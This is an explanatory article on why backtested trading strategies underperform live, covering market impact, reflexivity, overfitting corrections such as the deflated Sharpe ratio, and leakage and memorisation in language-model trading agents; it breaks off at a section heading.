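# Why trading algorithms that pass historical tests fail in live markets

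## What a backtest does and what it holds fixed

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets. Some programs follow rules written by people, and others learn their rules from data. Before a firm lets a program trade with real money, it usually runs a backtest, which simulates the program's trading on recorded market data, and it normally approves the program if the result is good. Live results tend to be worse. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) followed rule-based strategies across their launch dates and found that their average volatility-adjusted return fell from 4.1 per cent a year in the twelve months before launch, when the track record was simulated, to 1.0 per cent in the first twelve live months. The drop appeared in nearly every asset class and was larger than simple reversion to the mean would predict.

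A trading strategy is a rule that turns the information available at a given moment into orders. One simple strategy is to check a share's closing price once a month, hold the share if the price is above its average over the past 200 days, and sell it otherwise. A strategy built on a large language model may also use news, choose among several assets and set the price at which to cut a loss. Either kind can be written as a function $\pi$ that takes the information $I_t$ known at time $t$ and returns an action, $a_t = \pi(I_t)$.

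### Orders and the order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell at each price, according to the survey *Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A buy order commits its owner to buy up to a certain quantity at no more than a stated price, and a sell order commits its owner to sell at no less than a stated price. If a new order matches one already waiting, the trade happens at once, and traders call the new order a market order. Otherwise it joins the book as a limit order and stays there until someone trades against it or its owner withdraws it.

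The bid is the highest price of any waiting buy order, and the ask is the lowest price of any waiting sell order. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread, and their midpoint is the mid price. With a bid of 9.99 dollars and an ask of 10.00, the spread is one cent, or about 10 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one per cent). A trader who buys and immediately sells with market orders loses the spread. Limit orders can get a better price, but they may never trade, and in most books orders at the same price trade in the order they arrived.

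Trades take place at the price of the waiting order. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) illustrates this with an order book for Microsoft shares in which the ask is $24.069. A buyer sends an order for 2,000 shares with a limit of $24.08, takes everything on offer up to that price, and still has 300 shares to buy. Those 300 become the new best bid at $24.08, and the ask rises to $24.09. How far an order moves prices depends on liquidity, meaning how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

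### The Sharpe ratio

Investors rarely judge a strategy on its profit alone, because a high return may only reflect high risk. The usual yardstick is the Sharpe ratio, after the economist William Sharpe: the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Gundersen (2022), in *The Sharpe Ratio*, separates the expected ratio from the historical one. Write $d_t$ for the strategy's return in period $t$ minus the return on a risk-free asset such as a Treasury bill, and $\bar d$ for its average over $T$ periods. Then

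$$S = \frac{E[d]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[d]}}, \qquad \hat S = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)^2}}.$$

The investor wants to know $S$, which concerns the future. A backtest supplies only $\hat S$.

Suppose a strategy earns 0.04 per cent a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 0.8 per cent. Its daily Sharpe ratio is 0.05, and multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 0.79. If each day's trading costs one basis point more than the tester assumed, the annual ratio falls to about 0.60. The multiplication is exact only when one day's return doesn't help predict the next. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) showed that multiplying monthly ratios by the square root of 12 is not generally valid either, and derived the margin of error for estimated ratios. Pension plans and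 consultants have nevertheless used the ratio to pick money managers, according to Institutional Investor's *Risk Gets Riskier*.

### A backtest, step by step

*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtest as a function. A simulation program, or engine, takes a strategy, a fixed set of price data and a cost specification, and returns a series of gains and losses.

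Yin and colleagues used daily closing prices for 180 large American companies from 2020 to 2024, adjusted for share splits and dividends. The data set has no volumes or order books, so it doesn't show how many shares were for sale at a given price.

Next the engine goes through the dates in order and applies the rule, which must use only what a trader could have known on the day, a requirement that is easy to get wrong. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026), a study of trading agents based on language models, first filled simulated orders at the session's opening price. That timing could make the results look too good, so the study repeated the test with each assessment used starting in the following session. Language models add another difficulty because they may have learned about later events. The study collected most of the model's answers after the dates in question, and timestamping the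 input does not remove what the model has learned since those dates.

The engine also assumes that every order is filled, whatever its size, and typically at the recorded price. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, the original simulation beat the real account by 25.8 percentage points over the same dates, partly because of unfilled orders and leftover holdings.

Costs are the fourth ingredient. Yin and colleagues used a flat baseline of 18 basis points of the value of every trade, with 15 for commission and 3 for slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price obtained. They ran the same strategies through five engines, which agreed exactly when costs were set to zero. With costs included, the total return of one strategy that reshuffled its whole portfolio every month differed by as much as 3.7 per cent between engines. One widely used engine divided the user's commission rate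 by 100 by default. Leaving costs out distorts results even more. *AutoQuant* (2025) kept one set of cryptocurrency trading signals fixed, varied the charges, and found that a test that included exchange fees could still overstate performance if it omitted slippage and funding payments (the periodic charges for holding certain futures contracts).

The last step turns the simulated gains and losses into summary figures such as total return and the Sharpe ratio. A method can score well on one figure and badly on another. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 AI trading methods on 2025 data. The method with the highest alpha, the return not explained by exposure to the market, lost 43 per cent of its money.

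### The assumption about prices

None of the inputs to a backtest represents other traders as people who might act differently. Let $P^0$ be the path that prices took without the strategy and $P^\pi$ the path they take when strategy $\pi$ is trading. If $h_t$ is the number of shares the strategy holds between $t$ and $t+1$, and $C$ is the total cost of trading, its profit on any path $P$ is

$$V(\pi, P) = \sum_t h_t\,(P_{t+1} - P_t) - C.$$

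The backtest reports $V(\pi, P^0)$ with an assumed $C$, while the live account receives $V(\pi, P^\pi)$ with the real one. Prices affect $V$ both directly and through the holdings $h_t$, which come from applying the rule to the prices, so a strategy that moves prices also changes its own later decisions. The two paths are practically the same for someone buying a hundred shares of a heavily traded company, but they diverge as the orders grow or as other people begin to notice them.

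Take a strategy that decides to buy 1,000 shares when the book offers 100 at 10.00 dollars, 300 at 10.01 and 600 at 10.03. The backtest fills the whole order at 10.00 and records a cost of 10,000 dollars. A real market order works up through the book:

$$100 \times 10.00 + 300 \times 10.01 + 600 \times 10.03 = 10{,}021.$$

The average price is 10.021, which is 21 basis points worse than 10.00, even before other traders react. The flat slippage allowance of 3 basis points would have covered $3 of the $21 in extra cost. For an order of only 100 shares, the same allowance would have been too high, since all of them were available at 10.00. Suppose the predicted price rise before the sale is 30 basis points and the other side of the book is just as thin. Buying and selling together cost about 42 basis points, so a trade that shows a gain of 30 basis points in the backtest loses about 12.

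The error carries over to the next order. In the live market, the 1,000 shares are gone and the next seller may ask 10.05. The recorded book still lists those shares, so a second simulated purchase a moment later can fill at 10.00 again.

A tester with full order-book data can correct part of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) divides market impact, the price change caused by a trader's own orders, into two components. Direct impact comes from using up the waiting orders, and recorded books are enough to model it. Indirect impact comes from other participants adjusting to the algorithm, which recorded books don't help to model because the data "does not react to simulated trades".

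### Reflexivity

The financier George Soros calls this kind of circular influence reflexivity. In trading the word refers to the two-way influence in which traders act on prices and their actions change the prices they act on. Soros set the idea out in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) as a pair of equations, which Kwong (2009), in *Mathematical analysis of Soros's theory of reflexivity*, reproduces:

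$$y = f(x), \qquad x = \varphi(y).$$

Here $x$ is the situation and $y$ is the participants' view of it. The cognitive function $f$ leads from the situation to the view, and the manipulative function $\varphi$ leads from the view back to the situation through people's actions. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, explains the difference with two sentences. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes. "I love you" may change the feelings of the person who hears it, and their response may change whether the statement is true.

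Markets also change for reasons unrelated to a given trader. A frost that ruins a coffee harvest raises the price of coffee whether or not a particular algorithm is running. The frost may wreck a strategy designed using only data from frost-free years, but a longer record would have shown the danger. A longer record would not reveal reflexive change, because the prices involved occur only if the strategy trades. *The Theory of Reflexivity* (Soros, 2004) describes participants as facing facts that their own decisions will shape, whereas a backtest treats those facts as given.

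Soros's claim goes beyond trading costs. He argues that a wrong price can change the value it is supposed to reflect, as when a company issues shares at an inflated price and so raises its earnings per share. He concludes that equilibrium in markets is exceptional. Kwong qualifies this by treating the two equations as a loop, in which each value of $x$ produces the next, $x_{i+1} = \varphi(f(x_i))$, and showing that a resting point can exist. Near that point, whether the price settles or moves away depends on the product of the slopes of the two functions. If the product is 0.5, a price 1 per cent above its resting level is 0.5 per cent above it after one round and 0.25 per cent after two. If it is 1.2, the gap grows each round and exceeds 6 per cent after ten. The loop can therefore calm a market or destabilise it, depending on how strongly traders react to prices and how much their trading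 moves prices.

Soros restricts reflexivity to situations with thinking participants. He asks whether a stock-trading program counts as one but does not settle the question. The answer makes little difference for a backtest because, whether or not a program thinks, if its orders are large enough to move prices, they change the prices it reads next.

### Three gaps between the test and the account

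The distance between a backtest and live trading breaks into three parts. Let $B$ be the profit in the backtest and $L$ the profit in the live account. Between them lie two quantities that nobody observes directly: $F$, the profit the strategy would make on future prices if its orders moved nothing and cost what the tester assumed, and $O$, its profit once its own orders use up the book but everyone else behaves as before. Then

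$$B - L = (B - F) + (F - O) + (O - L).$$

In a hypothetical case, a strategy that returns 12 per cent in a backtest might return 7 per cent on new data, 5 per cent after its own trades also affect prices, and 2 per cent after other traders respond.

The difference $B - F$ arises because people choose strategies by their past results, and the future differs from the past. Yu and colleagues moved eight machine-learning methods from a backtest to paper trading, in which a program sends orders to an exchange with simulated money. All eight had made money in the 2025 backtest, with a median return of 36.0 per cent. Between June and September 2026, their median return was −9.8 per cent, while Bitcoin rose by 30 per cent. Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since six methods of other kinds lost money in the backtest but made money from June to September. A change in market conditions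 probably helped them.

The strategy's own orders account for $F - O$. The order-book example is a small case. For a large order spread over hours or days, the price tends to move roughly with the square root of the order's size. Yu and colleagues traded four methods live for four weeks, and three earned less than in paper trading over the same dates, by up to 6.38 percentage points. The difference between the intended and obtained prices was nearly six times as large in live trading. The sample is small, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the orders from other flaws in the simulated exchange.

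Rerunning the backtest on the live dates does not recover $F$ exactly, because the prices recorded on those dates already include the effect of the strategy's trading. If its purchases pushed the closing price up, the rerun counts that rise as part of the strategy's return.

$O - L$ comes from how other people respond to the strategy. Market makers may move their quotes when they detect a large buyer, rivals may find the same pattern and trade ahead of it, and funds with similar holdings may all sell in the same hour. *Reflexivity unpacked* argues that Soros largely neglected this last possibility, the role of shared mental models in forming bubbles. In practice, other people's reactions are hard to separate from the strategy's own impact, because any price move measured during a real order already includes some of them. Simulators in which other orders respond to the algorithm are designed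 to reproduce these reactions, but they depend on assumptions about how people would behave. Historical data gives limited guidance on those assumptions, because nobody had reason to respond to the strategy before its launch.

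## Overfitting: choosing the best of many past results

Overfitting means choosing a strategy that matches chance patterns in past data and so does worse on new data. It can make a strategy fail in live trading even if the strategy's orders move no prices and no rival notices it. In the notation above, overfitting belongs to $B - F$, the part of the gap that doesn't depend on how the market responds.

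In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) demonstrated overfitting with 1,000 artificial daily prices, about four years' worth. The prices followed a random walk, in which past prices carry no information about the next change. The researchers then searched for the best monthly trading rule by varying the business day on which it enters the market, how long it holds the position, the loss at which it exits, and whether it bets on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations entered on the eleventh business day and held for four days. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a test that treated it as the only rule tried gave a less than 1 per cent chance that the true ratio was below zero.

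The rule had no edge from the first day after the sample, whoever else was trading, because the prices contained no pattern to find. Competitors do sometimes find a genuine pattern and trade the profit away, so if the prices had been real, a fund that lost money on this rule might have blamed them.

### Why the best of many worthless strategies looks good

Take a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is zero and test it on $y$ years of data with $q$ returns a year, so $T = yq$ returns in all. The ratio measured per period has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{q}$ to make it annual gives

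$$\sqrt{q}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{yq}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}.$$

The number of returns per year cancels out, so when the true ratio is zero, using more years of data makes the estimate more precise but using hourly prices instead of daily ones does not. Over five years the standard error is 0.45, and a worthless strategy has about a 1.3 per cent chance of showing a ratio of 1 or more.

Now suppose a researcher tests $N$ independent worthless strategies and keeps the best. Measured in standard errors, each result is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The highest of them is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. As $N$ grows, the highest draw, suitably rescaled, approaches the Gumbel distribution, a standard model of extreme values whose mean is $\gamma \approx 0.577$. This leads to the approximation that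 Bailey and colleagues use:

$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{y}$ turns this into the annual Sharpe ratio that the best of the $N$ should show by luck.

With 45 trials, the first term uses the level that one normal draw in 45 exceeds, which is 2.01. The second uses the level that one in about 122 exceeds, which is 2.40. The weighted average is $0.423 \times 2.01 + 0.577 \times 2.40 = 2.24$. Dividing by the square root of five years, also 2.24, gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.00, even though every strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero.

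| Independent worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

If a researcher tests 45 independent strategies on five years of data, the probability that at least one reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck is about 44 per cent. Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 configurations is "almost guaranteed" to find such a ratio. The expected value of the best ratio is 1, but a few very lucky cases pull up that average. Even so, a researcher who gets a ratio of 1 this way has learned almost nothing about the strategy.

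### Minimum backtest length

The last column of the table is what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. Solving the expression above for $y$ gives

$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{S^*}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{(S^*)^2},$$

where $S^*$ is the Sharpe ratio that the researcher wants luck not to reach on average. The bound on the right is easy to work out by hand but generous: for 45 trials and a ratio of 1 it gives 7.6 years instead of 5. The formula also works in reverse. With only two years of data, seven trials are enough to bring the expected best ratio to about 1.

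Even a simple strategy with seven on/off settings has 128 possible combinations. If these behaved as independent strategies with no real edge, the best would show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 on one year of data.

In practice, the trials are rarely independent. Two rules that buy on the eleventh business day, one holding for four days and the other for five, own the same shares on most of the same dates. If all 8,800 rules in the seasonal experiment had been independent, the formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9. The winner reached 1.27, roughly what the formula predicts for 100 independent trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate sources of variation a set of series contains. They also warn that a backtest longer than the minimum length may still be overfit.

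All of this requires knowing $N$, which published backtests almost never report. Bailey and colleagues compare the omission to an old fraud. A manager emails a market forecast to 102,400 people, telling half that prices will rise next month and half that prices will fall. He then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats this with the rest. After ten months, 100 people have seen ten correct forecasts and don't know about the people who got wrong ones. A researcher who shows only the winning backtest leaves investors in the same position, though usually without meaning to deceive them.

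How the chosen strategy performs later depends on whether its past returns affect its future ones. In a simulation with 1,000 random walks, the one with the best first half did no better or worse than average in the second. Bailey and colleagues then adjusted every path to have the same average over the whole period, and the paths with the best first halves now had the worst second halves. They conclude that a good overfit backtest is often followed by losses. However, the adjustment guarantees this reversal, because a path with an above-average first half must have a below-average second half to reach the fixed average. Real strategies would behave this way only if their gains tended to reverse, as might happen after too many investors adopt the same strategy.

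### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The minimum backtest length is a rule for planning a search. For a finished one, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow the normal distribution. The standard test compares the measured ratio $\hat S$ with zero. The deflated version compares it with $S_0$, the best ratio that luck would be expected to produce:

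$$\mathrm{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat S - S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g_3\hat S + \frac{g_4-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right), \qquad S_0 = \sqrt{V}\;E[\max\nolimits_N].$$

Here the ratios are per period, not annual, and $V$ is the variance of the measured ratios across all trials. The skewness $g_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis $g_4$ is 3 for normal returns and is higher when extreme days are more frequent. The result is between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means luck is an unlikely explanation.

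For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns, the formula gives more than 0.999 if the researcher tried no other strategy, because $S_0$ is then zero. If the strategy is the best of 45, and the 45 ratios vary as much as luck alone would make them, the formula gives 0.87, which is below the usual 0.95 threshold. A skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10 would lower this to 0.84. With normal returns, the best of 45 would pass at 0.99 if its annual ratio were 2.0.

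A related method from Harvey and Liu (2013) calculates how large a "haircut" to apply to a reported Sharpe ratio, given the number of tests behind it, and sets a minimum profit that a strategy must reach to count as significant. Both corrections depend on a full count of the tests, and leaving some out makes a strategy look better than it should.

### What happens to a hold-out sample

The most common safeguard is the hold-out sample. The researcher designs the strategy on one part of the data and tests it on a part held back. If the researcher tests only one strategy on the held-back data, and only once, the result is a fair estimate of that strategy's performance.

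The hold-out sample no longer provides an independent test once a researcher changes a failed strategy and tries it again on the same data. Suppose the sample is the most recent year. A worthless strategy has about a 16 per cent chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1 over that year. If the researcher tries ten independent versions, the chance that at least one does so is 82 per cent, and the expected best ratio is 1.57. Choosing the best version then amounts to fitting the strategy to the hold-out sample, as if no data had been kept back. The report on that version looks the same as one on a strategy that passed at the first attempt.

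Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, compare choosing the best of many backtests to testing a headache pill that does nothing. If each trial has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and the company keeps changing the pill's colour, about one version in 20 will appear to work. Each trial is statistically sound, but the company would be wrong to treat the successful one as if it were the only one. Their free online tool shows the effect on simulated prices. In one example, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the data used to find it and −0.18 on the rest of the data.

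*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) lists further problems with hold-out samples, which arise even when the researcher looks at the held-back data only once. Most market data are public, and anyone who has worked in finance remembers roughly what happened in the years kept back. Someone designing a strategy today knows that shares crashed in March 2020 and recovered within months, and can hardly avoid using that knowledge. Hold-out samples also need a lot of data. Some statisticians advise against them with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. Keeping back the latest years means designing the strategy without the data most like the present, while keeping back the earliest means testing it on a market that may no longer exist.

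A stricter version tests a strategy on prices that do not exist yet, so nobody can have tuned the strategy to them. David Leinweber and Jacob Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of prices. But one strategy's results over six months are still very noisy, with a standard error of 1.4 on the annual Sharpe ratio.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

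Bailey and colleagues proposed a measure that uses all of the data both to choose strategies and to test them. The probability of backtest overfitting is the probability that the strategy with the best results on the data used for selection ranks below the median of all the candidates on other data. They estimate it with a procedure called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

1. Put the profits and losses of every configuration tried into a table, with one column for each of the $N$ configurations and one row for each of the $T$ dates.
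2. Cut the rows into an even number $S$ of consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. Four blocks give six choices, and 16 blocks give 12,870.
4. For each choice, join the chosen blocks into a training set and the remaining blocks into a test set. Calculate every configuration's Sharpe ratio on the training set and pick the winner. Then rank all the configurations on the test set, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, and note the winner's rank $r$.
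5. Convert the rank to $\omega = r/(N+1)$ and then to the logit $\lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is negative when the winner falls below the median. The share of choices with a negative $\lambda$ is the estimated probability of backtest overfitting.

With nine configurations, for example, a training winner that ranks third from the bottom on the test set has $\omega = 0.3$ and $\lambda = -0.85$, so the split counts as a failure. If it ranks eighth from the bottom, $\lambda$ is 1.39 and the split counts as a success. Every training set also serves as a test set. Each block keeps its days in order, so shuffling the blocks preserves daily and weekly patterns.

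The procedure can distinguish between two backtests that look alike. For the seasonal rule on random-walk prices, the estimated probability of overfitting was 55 per cent, about what picking a configuration at random would give. Bailey and colleagues then added a real seasonal effect to a second price series by raising the average return on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best rule on that series had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not far from the 1.27 of the best rule on the random walk, but its probability of overfitting was only 13 per cent.

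A high estimate doesn't prove that all the candidate strategies are bad. In another test, 99 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over 1,000 days and one had a ratio of 1. The estimate was between 0.7 and 0.8, because the good strategy usually didn't have the best training results. Doubling the length of the record reduced it to between 0.4 and 0.5. These estimates are probably higher than real strategies would give, because each strategy's ratio was fixed for the whole record, so a worthless strategy that was lucky in one half had to be unlucky in the other.

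The estimated probability of backtest overfitting is also high when the strategies are equally good, because none of them stays ahead of the others. A researcher can lower the estimate by adding configurations that are bound to fail or by leaving out those that came close to the winner. Using the estimate to choose a strategy would overfit the estimate itself. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a selection process when the probability is above 5 per cent, a convention borrowed from significance tests.

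Bailey and colleagues "strongly suspect" that overfitting explains much of the failure of systematic hedge funds to meet expectations, but they did not measure its effect. The fall in average returns after rule-based strategies go live, described earlier, is consistent with their suspicion, because designers stop choosing among past results when a strategy launches.

### Language models that may know the outcome

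The designer of a language-model trading agent can vary many things. The review *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can trade differently from run to run, and running each configuration five times gives 60 results. A designer who picks the configuration with the best average is choosing among 12 candidates, but one who picks the best single run is choosing among 60. Even if all 12 configurations were worthless and independent, the expected best Sharpe ratio in a one-year test would be above 1.6.

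Such an agent's training data can also include the outcome of the test, whether or not anybody searched for a good configuration. Text from 2023 describes the markets of 2022, so a 2022 backtest of a model trained on that text partly measures recall, even if every document supplied during the test is correctly dated.

Xu and colleagues checked 18 studies of trading agents, published between 2022 and 2026, for six possible sources of error: the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, trading costs, the selection of configurations, and the range of market conditions. No study fully documented any of the first five where it applied. Eleven of the 16 studies in which memory could matter reported nothing about it. The reviewers found no corrections for multiple testing and no calculations of the deflated Sharpe ratio or the probability of backtest overfitting. For market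 conditions, the review gives the number of studies that reported results for at least two distinct market periods as four in its text but six in its table.

Some systems were clearly selected using the test data. FinMem, an agent with layered memory, had several risk settings, and its designers chose the one with the highest return during the test. They also repeated the experiment five times and ran a significance test, but repetition measures how much the results vary from run to run and doesn't correct for choosing the setting on test results. FinCon, a system of cooperating agents, required each share to have more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined, so news from the test period helped decide which companies were eligible.

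The tests were also short. Of the ten studies that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Xu and colleagues chose their sample by hand, so it can't show how common these problems are in the field. Missing documentation doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but it prevents readers from applying the corrections described above.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect of leaks directly. The benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the American share market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rise between January and November 2026. The agents trade shares in 56 large companies. They decide after every fifth day's close, see only headlines that have already appeared, and trade at the next day's opening price.

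Wang uses a simple trading rule to show why the exact time of publication matters. The rule buys a share for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so they can use news published at 16:05 to trade at that day's 16:00 close. Tested this way on 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When Wang used the publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The 178 headlines published after the close explain the difference. The same mistake did not help the language-model agents, because they bought at the next open, when the price already reflected the evening's news. How much a leak inflates the results therefore depends on the trade prices the backtest assumes.

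To test whether models remembered past price movements, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how particular shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. For windows after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, showed no measurable memory. But seeing real company names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts when it had to predict prices from market data. Wang also compared 43 pairs of runs with and without real names and dates, and the main difference was that agents that saw the names held more shares. So a model can remember a period without that memory improving its results on a particular task, though a different prompt might lead it to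 use the memory.

Across 91 runs of six models, no run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3 per cent a year, with a margin of error from −4.7 to 0.1. In the median run, exposure to the whole market and to common styles such as growth shares accounted for 78 per cent of the return. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in randomly chosen shares from the same industry on the same day. In a single run, only an alpha of at least about 14 per cent a year would have stood out from the noise. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Ranking models by one run each is therefore another way of selecting on luck. The results cover general-purpose agents that traded shares in large companies on public news, and an agent with private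 data might do better.

Testing a model only on dates after its training data end keeps it from relying on memory, but makes the test short. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data run to January 2026 according to its developer Anthropic, had a little over nine months of unseen prices by the end of the benchmark. Over a period that short, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is more than 1.1. Waiting for five years of clean data isn't practical, because by then the model will be obsolete. Live arenas, where agents trade on prices as they arrive, avoid the memory problem but also have too little data. Some researchers train models only on text from before a fixed date, which makes long tests possible if the dates of the texts are reliable. Xu and colleagues note that comparing results before and after the end of training is less conclusive than it seems, because the market may have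 changed at the same time.

### Corrections for chance on fixed prices

Wang's benchmark charges for market impact, and the charge grows with the square root of the order's share of the day's trading volume. For a stock whose price typically moves 2 per cent a day, an order for 1 per cent of the daily volume costs an extra 20 basis points. The simulation subtracts this from the agent's money but still uses the recorded price for the next day. This is a reasonable simplification for an account of 100,000 dollars trading America's largest companies.

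The statistical corrections for overfitting do not account for how a fund's own orders move prices. The deflated Sharpe ratio depends on the length of the record, the shape of the returns, and the number and spread of the trials. The probability of backtest overfitting depends only on the table of profits and losses, and Bailey and colleagues point out that mistaken trading costs in the table carry through to the estimate. If the costs are a flat percentage of each trade, a fund planning to invest one million dollars and a fund planning to invest ten billion will have the same table and get the same probability, although the second fund's orders would change the prices used to make the table.

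## Market impact: how a strategy's own orders move the price

A large fund usually splits an order into many small ones and sends them to the exchange over minutes, hours or days. Traders call the whole order a metaorder and its pieces child orders. A fund that wants 500,000 shares of a company might send 1,000 child orders of 500 shares each over a day.

### What happens while a metaorder trades

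Part of the impact is direct, because each child order uses up waiting orders, as described earlier. A fund can avoid this by keeping each child order smaller than the quantity on offer at the best price, but the price still moves.

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) examined single market orders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, including orders too small to use up the shares available at the best price. These small orders do not move the price immediately. But after the market had traded a further quantity equal to the order's size, the price had on average moved in the order's direction, by an amount roughly proportional to the square root of that size.

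The delayed move comes from the traders who sell to the fund. Many are market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the spread. A market maker who has just sold 500 shares to the fund now owns fewer than it wants, and may suspect that the fund will buy more. Either is reason enough to ask for a higher price next time. In the Tokyo data, the more cautious sellers raised their price after a first sale by over 2 per cent of the share's typical daily movement, which is over 4 basis points for a share that moves 2 per cent a day. The sellers who supplied most of the shares raised their price by less, and all the sellers made smaller increases as they sold more.

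When a metaorder (a large order executed as many smaller ones) ends, the price tends to drift back. The part of the move that disappears is temporary impact, and the rest is lasting impact. Researchers disagree about how much lasts. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) describes the observed impact as decaying towards zero. *Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024) found that when exchange-traded funds bought shares, about half of the first day's impact reversed within five to ten days.

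A fund that values its position right after buying can show a gain that disappears as the price impact fades. Suppose a metaorder pushes the price up by 15 basis points, with the increase proportional to the square root of the quantity bought so far. The average price paid is then two-thirds of the way up, or 10 basis points above the starting price, since $\int_0^1\sqrt{u}\,du = 2/3$. The fund shows a paper gain of 5 basis points on the day it finishes buying. If half of the impact fades, the gain becomes a loss of 2.5 basis points, and if all of it fades, the loss is 10. The fund breaks even only if two-thirds of the impact lasts.

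### From the linear model to the square-root law

In the standard economic theory, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, market makers see the total of buying and selling but don't know who is behind it. Some of the buyers may know something good about the company, so heavy buying is weak evidence of good news, and the market makers raise the price in proportion:

$$\Delta P = \lambda Q.$$

Here $Q$ is the net quantity bought, and $\lambda$, known as Kyle's lambda, measures how much the price moves per unit of $Q$. Doubling the order doubles the move. The move is permanent because the price has absorbed the information in the order.

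Measurements mostly give a different curve. The square-root law relates the average move $I$ to the size of the metaorder $Q$, the volume $V$ that the whole market trades in a day, and the daily volatility $\sigma$, which is the standard deviation of the asset's daily returns:

$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}.$$

The constant $Y$ is usually close to 1. *The Market Impact Puzzle* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2020) gives the example of a share with a volatility of 2 per cent and an order for 5 per cent of the day's volume. With $Y = 1$, the formula gives an impact of $0.02 \times \sqrt{0.05}$, or about 45 basis points.

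Suppose the linear model and the square-root law both predict that an order for 1 per cent of daily volume moves a share's price by 20 basis points. For an order a hundred times smaller, the linear model predicts 0.2 basis points and the square-root law predicts 2. For an order four times larger, the linear model predicts 80 and the square-root law predicts 40. So a fund that measured its impact on large orders and scaled it down in proportion would think its small orders cost almost nothing.

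*The Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Bouchaud, 2024) reports that the time a metaorder takes hardly affects how far it moves the price, as long as the fund's share of current trading is not too large. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth compare two metaorders of the same size, one making up 0.1 per cent of trading while it runs and the other 1 per cent. In the data, they do not find the difference predicted by a common type of model, in which each trade has a fixed effect that fades over time. Under that model, the faster metaorder would move the price about 3.2 times as far.

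Kyle and Obizhaeva point out that square-root impact seems to guarantee a profit to anyone who buys in small pieces and sells all at once. If every order had its own lasting square-root impact, ten purchases of 100 shares would each raise the price by $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units, or 100 in all, while a single sale of 1,000 shares would lower it by only 32. The trader would buy at an average of about 52 units above the starting price and sell at an average of about 79. In practice this fails because the effect of the early purchases fades while the later ones are under way, and the ten purchases together move the price about as far as one purchase of 1,000 shares.

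### How much a strategy can trade

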